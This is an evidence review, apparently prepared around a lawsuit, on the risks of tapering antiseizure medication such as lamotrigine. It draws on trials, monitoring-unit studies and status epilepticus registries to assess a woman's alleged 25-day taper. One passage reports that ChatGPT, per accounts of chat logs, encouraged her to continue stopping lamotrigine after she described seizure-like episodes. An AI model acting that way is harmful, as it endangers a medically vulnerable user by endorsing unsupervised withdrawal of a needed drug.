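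Relapse rates differ widely between studies, and Lv and colleagues could explain only about a third of the variation. Rates among adults vary just as widely. For *Risk factors for seizure reoccurrence after withdrawal from antiepileptic drugs*, researchers telephoned patients, most of them adults, and identified 195 who had stopped medication after more than two seizure-free years. Of these, 119 (61%) had relapsed, four times the one-year rate in Norway. Patients who relapse may be easier to reach because they go back to their clinics, which would widen the gap, as would the Norwegian researchers' deliberate exclusion of some high-risk people.

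The length of time without seizures is the best-supported predictor of relapse, because researchers have tested it in randomised trials. AAFP's *When to Discontinue Antiepileptic Drug Therapy for Patients in Remission* summarises five trials in which 924 children stopped their drugs either before or after two seizure-free years. Those who waited relapsed less often. The evidence in adults is only observational, but it is consistent with this finding. In the British trial, the relative risk from stopping was lower in people with longer remissions. This suggests that stopping is riskier for people who have had no remission at all.

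### Fast tapers compared with slow ones

Reviewers at Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical trials, call a taper rapid if it takes three months or less. The taper alleged in the lawsuit was well under that limit. In *Rapid versus slow withdrawal of antiepileptic medicines*, Ayuga Loro, Gisbert Tijeras and Brigo (2022) searched for every randomised comparison of rapid and slow tapers up to November 2021 and found two, both in children. Ferlazzo, Giussani and colleagues (2022) then reported an Italian trial in adults in *Rapid versus slow withdrawal of antiepileptic monotherapy*.

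| People in the trial | Seizure-free before the taper | Result with the faster taper | Result with the slower taper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 children | At least 2 years | One month: 20 of 30 stayed seizure-free | Six months: 15 of 27 stayed seizure-free |
| 149 children | 2 or 4 years | Six weeks: 40 of 81 seizure-free at one year | Nine months: 44 of 68 seizure-free at one year |
| 48 adults | At least 2 years | 60 days: 1 of 23 relapsed within a year | 160 days: 3 of 25 relapsed within a year |

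The trial of 57 children is the only one with a taper about as fast as Wan's alleged schedule, and the children in the faster group did slightly better. This is weak evidence, because families and doctors knew which taper each child was on, and the researchers did not explain how they had randomised the children. The groups were also small, with about 30 children in each, so these results could have occurred by chance even if the one-month taper was a good deal worse than the six-month one.

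By contrast, the 1994 trial of 149 children tended to favour the slower taper. At one year, 49% of the six-week group were seizure-free, compared with 65% of the nine-month group. The ratio of the two is 0.76, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 1.01, so chance could just about account for the difference. Part of the difference may also arise because the Cochrane reviewers seem to have counted children who dropped out as having relapsed, and 16 had left before the taper began. When the trial's own researchers analysed the remaining 133 children, of whom 53 relapsed, they found no significant difference between the tapers. The gap had also narrowed by the second year.

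In *Antiseizure Medication Withdrawal in Seizure-Free Patients* (2021), the American Academy of Neurology judged that, for seizure-free children, cutting the dose by a quarter every 10 to 14 days is "probably" no different from cutting it by a quarter every two months, the intervals used in the 1994 trial. Ayuga Loro and colleagues, however, rated the certainty of that trial's results as very low and declined to recommend any speed. Their caution seems more justified because the one-year figures came so close to showing harm.

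Ferlazzo and colleagues cite the 1994 trial as agreeing with their own, but they appear to have reversed its result by counting the children who stayed seizure-free as relapses. They report that 40 of 81 and 44 of 68 children relapsed, a total of 84, but the trial had 53 relapses. If the same numbers are the children who stayed seizure-free, they give exactly Cochrane's ratio of 0.76.

Their own trial is limited by its small size. They planned to enrol 350 adults at Italian epilepsy centres but had recruited only 48 when enrolment ended in February 2020. Doctors cut the dose by about 20% every 15 days in the fast group and every 40 days in the slow one. Four people relapsed. Nobody had status epilepticus, was injured in a seizure or died.

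The researchers aimed to show that the fast taper was "non-inferior", meaning that it did not raise the relapse rate by 15 percentage points or more. The fast taper met this standard, because the confidence interval ran from 27 points in its favour to 12 points against it. But the researchers had chosen the 15-point margin when they expected about 35% of patients to relapse, and only 12% of the slow group did. At that rate, the fast taper could have doubled the risk of relapse and still met the standard. Two more relapses among the 23 people in the fast group would have made it fail. Ferlazzo and colleagues conclude that relapse is unrelated to how long the taper takes, but four relapses are too few to support that conclusion.

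The Italian trial allowed nine drugs, including lamotrigine. But at least 35 of the 48 patients took levetiracetam, oxcarbazepine or topiramate, so at most 13 took lamotrigine across the two groups. The trial therefore provides almost no direct information about how fast people can safely stop lamotrigine.

Unrandomised studies have not settled how quickly to taper. *Risk factors of recurrence after drug withdrawal in children with epilepsy*, a Chinese study of 80 children, favours tapers of more than six months, but children on longer tapers may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their risk. Lv and colleagues write that they could not account for taper speed, among other factors, in their 19 studies. *Discontinuation of antiseizure medication in patients with epilepsy*, a German review, concludes that reliable data on taper length in adults are still lacking, and the Italian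 trial is the only adult study it cites. The three randomised trials together involved 254 people.

### Why Wan could not have joined these trials

One trial detected no harm from a one-month taper in children, and another detected none from a 60-day taper in adults. These results do not show that a 25-day taper would be safe for someone like Wan, mainly because the participants differed from her. The Italian researchers required at least two years without a seizure, and their patients had gone a median of 5.4 years. They accepted only people whose epilepsy had begun at 16 or later and who had never relapsed after stopping treatment. Wan met none of these criteria: she was still having seizures, her epilepsy had begun by the age of 14, and she had relapsed after stopping carbamazepine.

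The first of these matters most, because stopping a drug can bring back only the seizures it was preventing. In the British trial, 59% of the people assigned to stop had no seizure in the next two years. Many of them had probably outgrown their epilepsy, so the speed of the taper would have made no difference to them. Harm from a fast taper is hard to detect in a trial with many such people, even if it is real for those who still need the drug. Wan plainly still needed lamotrigine, which had reduced her seizures but not stopped them.

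The trials also measured whether a patient had a first seizure, which would have meant little in her case because she was almost certain to have one within days whether she tapered or not. Her risk was that seizures would become more frequent, last longer or become convulsive. Ayuga Loro and colleagues found no data on status epilepticus or death in either of the children's trials. The Italian trial recorded no cases of either, but zero cases among the 23 people on the fast taper is compatible with a true risk as high as 12%. The American Academy of Neurology's view that withdrawal "possibly" does not increase status epilepticus in adults also concerns people who were seizure-free beforehand.

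Except for the one-month taper in children, even the fast tapers in the trials were gentler than the alleged one. On day 25, when Wan's dose would have been zero on the alleged schedule, adults in the Italian fast group were still taking about 60% of their original dose, and those in the Norwegian trial about 80%.

Doctors also monitored the Italian patients, seeing them every 15 days for the first 60 days. Patients were to call the researchers within 24 hours of any seizure. Once the researchers were confident that a patient had had even one seizure, they told the patient to restart medication and come in within 72 hours. Wan reported episodes that looked like seizures, but according to accounts of the chat logs, ChatGPT encouraged her to continue coming off lamotrigine.

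The trials count against one version of the parents' case, that stopping these drugs quickly commonly causes a strong rebound. If it did, some seizure-free patients should have had seizures during the taper or soon afterwards. Nobody in the Italian trial's fast-taper group relapsed in the first month, though they had made only part of the reduction by then. This is modest evidence against a large rebound from the drugs those patients took, but it doesn't rule out a small rebound or one specific to lamotrigine.

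The trials also cannot show that 25 days was worse for Wan than 60 days or six months would have been. Nobody has run a randomised trial in which people with frequent seizures come off an effective drug at home with nothing to replace it, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one. *Timing for Starting Antiseizure Medication Withdrawal After Epilepsy Surgery in Adults*, a recent study from 12 specialist centres, included only people who were seizure-free before they began to stop, as the earlier trials did.

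The randomised trials give more support to Poolos's objection to a taper at any speed. Stopping medication roughly doubled the risk of a seizure even in people chosen because they seemed likely to manage without it, and the absolute increase was generally larger in those at higher risk. For people whose epilepsy is still active, the closest evidence on speed comes from hospital wards where doctors reduce medication to record seizures. In *Dual mechanism of anti-seizure medications in controlling seizure activity*, 28 adults on such wards had markedly more seizures a day once the taper began.

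## Rapid withdrawal under observation in hospital

Neurologists sometimes withdraw antiseizure medication within days from people who still have seizures, to record a seizure with cameras and electrodes. These patients resemble Wan more closely than the seizure-free people in the randomised trials did. After a reduction, their seizures become more frequent and often spread further through the brain, and about one patient in ten has a complication. The size of the reduction seems to matter more than its speed.

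The alleged taper was slow by the standards of these wards. If spread evenly over 25 days, it would remove 4% of the original dose each day, while most wards remove half on the first day.

### Why doctors provoke seizures

A monitoring unit is a hospital ward where staff record patients on video and EEG around the clock, usually for several days. Many of the patients are candidates for epilepsy surgery. Surgeons need to know where in the brain the seizures begin, so doctors try to record several typical ones. Someone who has four seizures a month has roughly an even chance of having none in a five-day stay. *Drug withdrawal in the epilepsy monitoring unit* (Kirby, Leach and colleagues, 2020) points out that a failed recording can mean another admission or no operation at all.

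Doctors also withdraw medication to settle a diagnosis, because some attacks that look like epilepsy have another cause. *Video-EEG-monitoring to guide antiseizure medication withdrawal* (Dhaenens-Meyer, Schriewer and colleagues, 2023) examines another use of monitored withdrawal at a German hospital, where doctors test whether patients can come off their drugs for good.

Wan's doctors had discussed surgery with her, so such an admission would have been a normal next step if she had wanted the operation. The doctors might not have needed to lower her dose much. Kirby and colleagues see little reason to reduce medication in people who have more than two seizures a week, and the highest estimate for Wan, ten a month, is slightly more than that.

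### Fast and slow withdrawal compared

*Randomized controlled study comparing the efficacy of rapid and slow withdrawal* (Kumar, Ramanujam and colleagues, 2018) reports the first randomised trial of the two approaches, which took place in India. The 140 participants, aged 2 to 80, had drug-resistant epilepsy and were assigned to a fast or a slow taper. Doctors reduced one drug at a time, by 30 to 50% a day in the fast group and by 15 to just under 30% in the slow group. The fast group stayed in hospital 1.8 days less on average, and nearly everyone in both groups had a useful recording.

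Seizure clusters, meaning several seizures close together, were the only complication that clearly differed between the groups. In the fast group, 11.9% of patients had a cluster within four hours, compared with 2.9% in the slow group, or about eight people compared with two. Kumar and colleagues found no difference in tonic-clonic seizures, status epilepticus or the use of midazolam, a fast-acting drug that stops seizures. The average dose reduction was about 68% in both groups, so the trial compared two speeds of reaching a similar dose.

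The trial was too small to show that slow and rapid withdrawal are equally safe. Status epilepticus occurs in about 1.5% of patients in monitoring units, or about one case in each group of 70, so the trial could have missed even a threefold difference. The researchers also excluded people with a history of status epilepticus or more than one seizure a day, according to the registry entry, MedPath's *A clinical trial to study the effect of slow and rapid withdrawal*.

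Doctors in Chengdu withdrew the drugs even faster. *Safety and efficacy of rapid withdrawal of anti-seizure medication* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the records of 110 adults, of whom 75 stopped all their drugs on admission and 35 took half on the first day and none on the second. The table compares their results with those of the Indian trial.

| Hospital | Withdrawal | People | Average time to first seizure | Cluster within four hours |
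|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 15 to just under 30% a day | 70 | 4.6 days | 2.9% |
| India | 30 to 50% a day | 70 | 2.9 days | 11.9% |
| Chengdu | Half on day one, the rest on day two | 35 | 1.3 days | 14.3% |
| Chengdu | Everything on day one | 75 | 0.8 days | 24.0% |

Seizures came sooner and clusters were more common with each faster schedule. However, the hospitals treated different patients, and the difference in clusters within Chengdu could be due to chance. But tonic-clonic seizures occurred in 31% of the people who stopped everything at once and 40% of those who took two days to stop. One person in each Chengdu group had status epilepticus.

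In the Chengdu study, as in most such studies, doctors chose how quickly to withdraw each patient's medication. If they taper slowly for the patients who seem most likely to have severe seizures, a slow taper will look more dangerous than it is. Motoki, Akamatsu and colleagues saw no status epilepticus with either rapid or slow withdrawal in *Comparison of Acute Withdrawal and Slow Taper of Antiseizure Medications* (2021), but they had only 57 patients.

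Kimford Meador, a Stanford neurologist who commented on the Indian trial for Neurology Today, said his hospital withdraws drugs faster than the trial did in its fast group. He would still consider a slow taper for some patients, including those whose medication has stopped their convulsions but not their smaller seizures. Wan may have been such a patient, but it is unclear whether lamotrigine was preventing convulsions as well as reducing her focal seizures.

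### How often something goes wrong

A meta-analysis of studies up to 2016 put the overall rate of adverse events in monitoring units at 7%. *Patient safety in Canadian epilepsy monitoring units* lists the meta-analysis's rates by type of event: 18.4% for seizure clusters, 1.8% for psychosis after a seizure, 1.5% for status epilepticus, 1.3% for falls and 0.5% for other injuries. The rate for clusters is higher than the overall rate, presumably because the studies did not all count the same events. Deaths are rare, although the MORTEMUS study identified 16 cases of SUDEP during monitoring.

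These figures mix patients whose drugs doctors reduced with others who stayed on their full dose. *Antiseizure medication reduction in long-term video-electroencephalographic monitoring for presurgical evaluation* (van Griethuysen, van Asch and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups among 843 people at eight European centres. Complications affected 10% of those who reduced their medication and 1% of those who did not. The comparison is imprecise because only 87 people stayed on their full dose, so the 1% represents one person. Doctors also chose whose dose to lower, and they lowered it more often in people with fewer seizures.

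At the University of South Alabama, doctors stop all antiseizure medication as soon as a patient arrives. Strobel, Ochoa and Nguyen (2024), in *Minimal Complication Rate in Immediate Full Withdrawal of Anti-seizure Medications*, reviewed 407 charts and reported complications in 29% of patients, mostly seizure clusters. Nobody fell or had convulsive status epilepticus. Three people had focal seizures that lasted 14, 18 and 36 minutes. The longest ended only after four doses of lorazepam, a sedative that stops seizures, while the 18-minute seizure stopped without treatment. All three patients had been taking at least three drugs, so their epilepsy may have been harder to control than Wan's. Strobel and colleagues call the practice safe for selected adults if staff give rescue drugs quickly and restart the usual medication within a reasonable time.

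### How a focal seizure becomes a convulsion

In *Impact of Antiseizure Medication Taper on Electroencephalographic Dynamics in Focal Epilepsy*, Ren, Hannan and colleagues used electrodes inside the brain to compare seizures in the same 30 people at their full dose and at half of it or less. The seizures started in the same place at both doses, but at the low dose a typical seizure reached 81% of the recording sites instead of 41%, and lasted 74 seconds instead of 33. Wider spread of this kind turns a focal seizure into a tonic-clonic one.

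These figures may be biased. The researchers analysed up to three seizures per person at each dose and preferred the more severe ones. Seizures were more frequent at the low dose, so there were more severe ones to choose from. However, *Dual mechanism of anti-seizure medications in controlling seizure activity* supports the main result. In about 40% of its 28 patients, seizures during the taper spread in patterns that had never appeared at the usual dose, and these seizures lasted longer.

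Whether withdrawal lengthens seizures in general is less certain. CURE Epilepsy's *Study Finds Antiepileptic Drug Withdrawal Increases the Likelihood for Epileptic Seizures* (2019) describes a study of 128 adults, also with electrodes in the brain, in which seizures became more likely but did not last longer. The long silence Wan's father remembered from their phone call would fit a seizure lengthened by withdrawal, but his recollection alone is not enough to establish that this happened.

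Convulsions are more common when doctors withdraw all of a patient's drugs. In a Danish study by Guld and colleagues, summarised by Kirby and colleagues, 52% of patients who came off all their drugs had tonic-clonic seizures, compared with 18% of the others. Part of the difference may come from how doctors chose which patients to take off everything. In Chengdu, most patients who had convulsions on the ward had had them before, but three had them for the first time.

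The drug level may matter most for people with no history of convulsions. *Optimizing Anti-Seizure Medication Taper in the EMU to Maximize Safety and Success* (Ghosn, Nix and colleagues, 2025) estimated blood levels from 639 patient records at the University of Pennsylvania. Convulsive seizures came at lower levels than other seizures in people who had never had a convulsion, but at about the same levels in people who had. If Wan had only ever had focal seizures, this result suggests that his history did not rule out a convulsion once the drug had gone.

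### What is known about lamotrigine

The clearest evidence that speed matters is for carbamazepine, which Wan took as a teenager. Malow and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health compared 4-day and 10-day tapers in patients on a monitoring ward. Patients on the 4-day taper had significantly more tonic-clonic seizures, according to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants.

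Lamotrigine may behave differently, partly because it leaves the blood more slowly. Kirby and colleagues give carbamazepine a half-life of 8 to 20 hours, compared with about a day for lamotrigine. They place lamotrigine among the antiseizure drugs that doctors can usually stop abruptly on a ward, but advise a graded reduction for carbamazepine and particular caution with benzodiazepines and barbiturates. The epilepsy unit in Geneva also withdraws carbamazepine more slowly than lamotrigine, according to *Changes of interictal epileptiform discharges during medication withdrawal and seizures*.

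OpenAI's lawyers could cite this advice because it treats lamotrigine as one of the easier drugs to stop quickly. But the advice is for provoking seizures in hospital patients who are being monitored and are expected to resume treatment soon.

Few researchers have studied the withdrawal of lamotrigine by itself. Ren and colleagues cite one such study (Wang-Tilz and colleagues, 2005) as agreeing with their own finding that seizures become more frequent and spread further. *Association of interictal epileptiform discharges and serum concentration of levetiracetam and lamotrigine* (Lang, Willno and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed recent data. The researchers, in Erlangen, Germany, took repeated blood samples during monitoring and counted the brief abnormal discharges that appear on the EEG between seizures. In the 22 patients on lamotrigine, these discharges were about five times as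 frequent as usual the day after a dose cut and about 15 times as frequent on the second and fourth days. They became less frequent again when doctors restored the drug.

This timing fits lamotrigine's half-life, and the discharges followed the blood level more closely than the dose. The average increase is very uncertain, though, and could plausibly be anywhere from 4-fold to 27-fold. Discharges are also a poor stand-in for seizures. Ren and colleagues found no change in discharges during withdrawal, and neurologists disagree about whether discharges promote seizures or help restrain them.

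Some withdrawal symptoms may not be seizures. *Is there a lamotrigine withdrawal syndrome?* (2002) describes a 26-year-old man whose doctors stopped his lamotrigine, 200 mg a day, and his valproate within four days. A few days later he could no longer feel pleasure, his hands trembled and sweated, and his pulse was slightly fast. This is one case, and stopping either drug could have caused his symptoms. The team at the National Institutes of Health also saw more panic and other psychiatric problems during withdrawal. A clinician hearing about Wan's strange sensations would have had to consider such a reaction as well as a seizure.

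### The safeguards, and withdrawal at home

Doctors accept the risk of withdrawal because the recording may lead to better treatment and because they prepare for a bad seizure before it happens. The usual precautions are:

- Before admission, doctors ask about past convulsions, injuries and status epilepticus, and obtain written consent. They may leave the dose alone in someone at high risk.
- Trained staff watch the patient and the recordings. Many units also track heart rate and breathing, according to *Seminars in epileptology*.
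- In Chengdu, every patient had an intravenous line before recording began, so that staff could give a drug at once. Hospital wards also have oxygen to hand.
- Doctors prescribe a rescue drug on admission and write down when nurses should give it, for example after a certain number of seizures or a certain length of time.
- Each day, doctors review the dose against the EEG, which can reveal seizures that the patient did not notice.
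- Patients resume their medication before they go home. Kirby and colleagues consider the full dose safe after a gap of up to three or four days, and suggest observing the patient for another 12 to 24 hours.

Not every unit meets this standard. In the four audits that Kirby and colleagues collected from Europe and the United States, between 59% and 79% of units had a written protocol for treating seizure clusters or status epilepticus.

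Some patients begin the reduction at home. In the European study, 544 people started before monitoring began, 72% of them at home. Van Griethuysen and colleagues found that complications were no more common among those who started early. A Dutch unit had patients begin up to four weeks before admission, depending on the drug's half-life. In hospital, 1.7% of these patients had status epilepticus, but that figure excludes anything that happened at home.

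Of the patients in the monitoring studies, these resemble Wan most closely, and their results suggest that lowering a dose at home is not always reckless. But their doctors had planned the reduction, and the patients were then admitted to hospital. In the alleged taper, Wan reached the lowest doses while alone in her apartment. Even when an admission is booked, the consensus guideline that Kirby and colleagues cite advises stopping drugs beforehand only in exceptional circumstances.

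Wan would also have spent longer at a low dose than most ward patients do. In Chengdu, monitoring lasted about three days and patients resumed their drugs on the day it ended. If Wan's dose was reduced evenly over 25 days, her blood level would have been below half its usual value for nearly two weeks before the estimated date of her death. Even if her daily risk then was no higher than a ward patient's, she faced it for several times as long.

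Complication rates in hospital also depend on treatment that she did not have. Staff in Chengdu gave intravenous rescue drugs to 11 of 110 patients, some of whom might otherwise have developed status epilepticus. Nobody knows how long the 36-minute seizure in Alabama would have lasted without lorazepam. Researchers have to study people who stop or miss their medication outside hospital to learn what happens when no one intervenes.

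## Seizures and status epilepticus after medication is stopped or missed at home

Stopping or missing medication is one of the most common causes of status epilepticus in people with epilepsy. In three studies of patients who reached hospital with status epilepticus from this cause, between 1% and 7% died. These figures exclude anyone who died at home before help came. In insurance records, people who did not take their antiseizure medication as prescribed had about three times the risk of death of those who did, though part of that difference is probably due to other differences between the two groups.

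### When a seizure becomes status epilepticus

Most tonic-clonic seizures stop by themselves within two or three minutes. In 2015 the International League Against Epilepsy, the main international body of epilepsy specialists, defined status epilepticus as a condition in which the mechanisms that normally end a seizure fail, or others start that abnormally prolong it. *Treatment of convulsive status epilepticus in Brazil* quotes the definition, which uses two time points. After the first, t1, the seizure is unlikely to stop without treatment, and after the second, t2, it can do lasting harm, including killing neurons.

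*Current Management of Generalized Convulsive Status Epilepticus in Children* puts t1 at 5 minutes and t2 at 30 minutes for tonic-clonic seizures. For focal seizures with impaired awareness, t1 is 10 minutes, the threshold that doctors in Modena, Italy, used in *Clinical outcomes and treatments effectiveness in status epilepticus resolved by antiepileptic drugs*. The limits for seizures without convulsions are less certain, but *Timing matters* cites a study in which 99% of focal seizures with impaired awareness ended within 7 minutes. By these standards, the silence of two minutes or more that Wan's father remembered was too short for status epilepticus.

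### Why it needs emergency drugs

A continuing seizure changes the brain in ways that make the seizure harder to stop. *Rethinking the classification of acute status epilepticus* (Xhepa, Gullino and De Stefano, 2026) describes the sequence. Neurons withdraw receptors for GABA from their surface and add receptors for the excitatory signal glutamate. Chloride builds up inside the cells, so GABA, which normally quietens neurons, increasingly excites them. Calcium also floods in and damages the mitochondria, which supply the cells' energy, and some neurons die.

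Doctors first give benzodiazepines, which strengthen GABA's effect. The longer a seizure lasts, the fewer GABA receptors remain for the drugs to act on, which helps explain why early treatment works better.

A long convulsion also strains the rest of the body, because the muscles use far more oxygen while breathing is impaired. *Timing matters* gives experiments on healthy primates as a basis for the older 30-minute definition of status epilepticus. In those experiments, the animals' bodies eventually could no longer compensate, and many of their neurons were damaged beyond repair. Patients whose seizures last more than 30 minutes are more likely to die than those whose seizures last 10 to 29 minutes.

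De Stefano, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Etiology on Mortality and Recovery in Patients With Status Epilepticus*, describe the treatment of 967 adults in Basel and Geneva. Doctors first injected a benzodiazepine into a vein, repeating it if necessary. If that failed, they gave another antiseizure medication, such as levetiracetam or valproate, and then a continuous anaesthetic. About a third of the patients needed the anaesthetic, and the seizures eventually stopped in 95%.

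Survival depends heavily on stopping the seizure. When status epilepticus began outside hospital, patients whose seizures continued despite treatment had 11 times the odds of dying within 30 days, according to Di Vito (2024), in *Prognostic factors and impact of management strategies for status epilepticus*. Part of this difference must come from the underlying illness, since the most dangerous causes also tend to produce the seizures that are hardest to stop. Doctors use the same emergency drugs whatever the cause. Lamotrigine tablets cannot replace these drugs, even for a patient who has just stopped taking lamotrigine, because someone who is convulsing cannot swallow safely.

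### How often missing medication is the cause

In the classic study, *A prospective, population-based epidemiologic study of status epilepticus in Richmond, Virginia* (1996), DeLorenzo, Hauser and colleagues tried to find every case of status epilepticus in the city between July 1989 and June 1991. A team on call day and night reviewed each report, usually within 24 hours, and confirmed 204 episodes in 166 people. Low blood levels of antiseizure medication were the most common cause in adults, found in 34% of adult cases, ahead of old brain damage (24%) and recent stroke (22%).

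Only 42% of the adults had a history of epilepsy, and the researchers counted low drug levels as a cause only in people with epilepsy. As a rough estimate, four in five of the adults with epilepsy had a low level when they arrived.

A low level does not prove that missed medication caused the episode. Many people with epilepsy stay well with levels below the usual range, and the study had no comparison group to show how common this was in Richmond. The researchers could also assign several causes to one case, so a patient with a low level might also have had an infection.

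More recent registries attribute a smaller share of cases to missed medication. Lattanzi, Giovannini and colleagues (2023), in *Acute symptomatic status epilepticus*, classified 633 episodes in Modena, and De Stefano and colleagues did the same for their 967 Swiss patients. The table compares their results with those from Richmond.

| Study | Cases linked to withdrawal or low levels | Deaths in those cases | Deaths in all cases |
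|---|---|---|---|
| DeLorenzo and colleagues, adults, 1989 to 1991 | 34% | 4% | 26% |
| Lattanzi and colleagues, 2013 to 2019 | 6.6% (42 of 633) | 7.1% (3 of 42) | 23.2% |
| De Stefano and colleagues, 2015 to 2023 | 10.1% (98 of 967) | 1.0% (1 of 98) | 7.9% |

The categories do not match exactly. The Italian one also includes unsuitable prescriptions, fever and lack of sleep in people with epilepsy, and the Swiss one, "withdrawal", may include alcohol withdrawal. The Richmond study counted deaths within 30 days of the seizures stopping, while the others counted deaths in hospital. It also used the old 30-minute definition of status epilepticus, so it excluded milder cases that doctors had stopped sooner.

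Age probably explains much of the fall in the share of cases. Half of the Modena episodes occurred in people of 74 or older, in whom a stroke or serious infection is a much more likely cause than missed epilepsy medication. Smaller studies that report on people with known epilepsy have results closer to Richmond's. *Status Epilepticus in a Tertiary Care Hospital in Morocco* reports that 14 of 23 intensive-care patients with epilepsy had been taking their medication irregularly. Horváth, Fekete and colleagues (2019) report in *The Outcome of Status Epilepticus and Long-Term Follow-Up* that 34 of 89 patients with epilepsy in eastern Hungary had not been attending their clinic regularly. They also list missed medication among the most common causes of status epilepticus in middle age.

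In all three registries, patients with withdrawal or low drug levels did better than average. In Richmond, 4% of them died, compared with 71% of adults whose brains had been deprived of oxygen. In Modena, death rates were above 30% when the cause was a new brain injury or an illness elsewhere in the body. In the Modena medication group, 21% of patients died or left hospital in a worse condition than before, compared with 56% of all patients. The death rates are imprecise. Three deaths among 42 patients are compatible with a true rate from under 2% to almost 20%.

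There are good reasons to expect a better outcome. Doctors can reverse the cause by replacing the missing drug, which they can't do after a stroke, and most of these patients have no new brain injury. Xhepa and colleagues add that status epilepticus after withdrawal is more often convulsive, which makes it easier to recognise than a seizure in a patient in a coma. The patients also tend to be younger and healthier. After De Stefano and colleagues adjusted for age, coma and other illnesses, none of the broad groups of causes clearly predicted death in hospital, though they did not report an adjusted figure for withdrawal alone.

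Older patients are much more likely to die after status epilepticus, whatever the cause. In Richmond, 13% of adults under 60 died, compared with 38% of older people. In German insurance data, the one-year death rate was 39.8% for all patients but 6.5% for those in their thirties, according to *Epidemiology, real-world treatment and mortality of patients with status epilepticus in Germany*. People of Wan's age who develop status epilepticus after stopping medication therefore usually survive if they are treated in hospital.

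Every patient in these registries reached a hospital, where staff could give the drugs described above. A person who has a long convulsion alone at home may get no treatment, and if they die there, no hospital registry will include the case. Nobody can therefore calculate from these studies how often status epilepticus kills people who are alone. *Mortality, and life expectancy in Epilepsy and Status epilepticus* estimates that status epilepticus accounts for about a tenth of all epilepsy-related deaths.

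### Missed medication, injuries and death

Insurance records can capture some of the harm that hospital registries miss. The best-known study to use them is RANSOM, which Edward Faught of the University of Alabama at Birmingham and colleagues published in the journal Neurology in 2008. It covered 33,658 people with epilepsy on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, between 1997 and 2006. The researchers divided each person's record into three-month periods and compared periods when the patient took enough medication with periods when they did not. The cutoff was 80% of the prescribed amount, according to the Daily Star.

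Brill (2008) reported for Medical Tribune that the death rate was 3.32 times as high during periods of poor adherence as during periods of good adherence (confidence interval 3.11 to 3.54). Emergency visits, hospital admissions and fractures were also more common. Because the sample was so large, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Confounding is a more serious problem. It arises when some other difference between the groups affects both whether people take their medication and whether they die. Someone who drinks heavily or is severely depressed may forget tablets and is also more likely to die of something other than epilepsy. Approaching death can also be the reason people stop their medication, as when a patient with advanced cancer no longer collects prescriptions. Researchers can adjust for age and sex, which insurance claims record, but the claims contain little about drinking,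 loneliness or how hard a person's seizures are to control.

In a statement carried by Medical Xpress' *Failure to take seizure drugs linked to increased risk of death* (2008), Faught acknowledged that patients miss medication for many reasons, including cost, side effects and pregnancy, but argued that none outweighs the danger of uncontrolled seizures. This is sensible advice, but it does not remove the confounding. *Impact of non compliance to anti epileptic drugs on morbidity*, a conference abstract apparently from an earlier phase of the same project, found a ratio of only 2.03 among 89,033 people before any adjustment. The estimate therefore seems to depend a lot on the method and on which patients the researchers include. GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of Lamictal, sponsored that earlier work and had a commercial interest in patients staying on their drugs.

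Studies elsewhere have had conflicting results. *Premature mortality of epilepsy in low- and middle-income countries* describes a Kenyan study in which people who did not keep to their treatment died at 3.4 times the rate of those who did. In Uganda there was almost no difference, with people with good adherence dying at 7.4 times the rate of the general population and people with poor adherence at 8.0 times. The Ugandan researchers relied on patients' own reports, and patients often overstate how regularly they take their tablets, which would hide a real difference.

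The links with poor adherence are usually weaker for outcomes less severe than death. In one American insurance database, patients with poor adherence had 48% higher odds of an emergency admission and 11% higher odds of any hospital admission, according to *Treatment compliance, treatment patterns, and healthcare utilization in epilepsy patients*. Such figures are hard to interpret. In the same study, people taking lamotrigine or one of three other drugs kept to their treatment better, and tended to need less hospital care, than people taking carbamazepine, topiramate or valproate. Better adherence may have kept them out of hospital, but their doctors may also have chosen those drugs for people with milder epilepsy.

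A Japanese study of 855 patients comes closer to Wan's situation because it distinguishes between types of seizure. *Forgetting to take antiseizure medications is associated with focal to bilateral tonic-clonic* links forgotten doses to focal seizures that spread and become convulsions. The hospital recordings showed the same change when doctors lowered the dose, so a causal link is more plausible than it would be from the Japanese survey alone.

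### One missed dose compared with a taper

Comparing people with themselves avoids much of the confounding. Goldenholz, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Does missing medication acutely change seizure risk*, followed 27 people with drug-resistant epilepsy for ten months. Their median age was 29 and they had at least three seizures a month, similar to Wan in both respects. Participants used their phones to record every seizure and every dose, taken or missed. Seizures were no more likely on the day after a missed dose than on other days, and there was still no link when the researchers counted missed doses over a week or allowed for each drug's half-life.

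Goldenholz and colleagues argue that their method could detect even a small effect. They tested it on artificial seizure records in which a missed dose led to a seizure only 5% of the time, and it found the link. But those records seem to have contained no seizures except those that followed a missed dose. A few extra seizures would be much harder to detect in a real patient who already has several a month. With 27 people and self-reported data, the study could have missed a modest increase in seizures.

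Its result is still plausible, because a single missed dose lowers the blood level only briefly. For the person in the earlier worked example, one missed dose would lower the level from about 7 µg/mL to about 5 before the next dose, and three days later it would be nearly back to normal. In an even 25-day taper, the average level would drop below 5 after about 11 days and keep falling. Goldenholz and colleagues make the same distinction and say their findings do not contradict the evidence of harm from long periods without medication.

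In a 2026 survey described in *When regulation disrupts treatment*, 96% of the American neurologists who responded had encountered breakthrough seizures after patients missed scheduled doses. They reported status epilepticus, fractures and lost jobs among the consequences when prescription rules left patients without their drugs. The survey cannot measure how often these events follow a missed dose, because neurologists rarely hear about missed doses that cause no trouble.

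### Reports on lamotrigine

Very little of this evidence concerns lamotrigine specifically. The Richmond study ended before the drug went on sale in the United States. The later registries and RANSOM's main result combine all antiseizure medications. Xhepa and colleagues explain that suddenly stopping an antiseizure medication can cause status epilepticus by weakening inhibition, strengthening excitation or both, but they do not distinguish lamotrigine from drugs that act on GABA.

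There are few direct reports, mainly the seizures in two people with bipolar disorder and the 2002 case report, both described earlier. The FDA label also gives the number of status epilepticus cases in the epilepsy trials, but those patients were taking lamotrigine at the time, so that number doesn't measure the risk of stopping it.

It is reasonable to believe that stopping lamotrigine can lead to status epilepticus in someone with active epilepsy, because the drug prevents seizures and stopping other antiseizure drugs can have this effect. How often this happens with lamotrigine is unknown.

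### Warning signs during a taper

The first sign that a dose has become too low may be much less obvious than a convulsion. In Richmond, 69% of adult cases of status epilepticus began as focal seizures, and most of these spread and became convulsions. DeLorenzo and colleagues estimated that they would have missed more than half of the cases that spread this way if they had not quickly interviewed families, nurses and ambulance crews.

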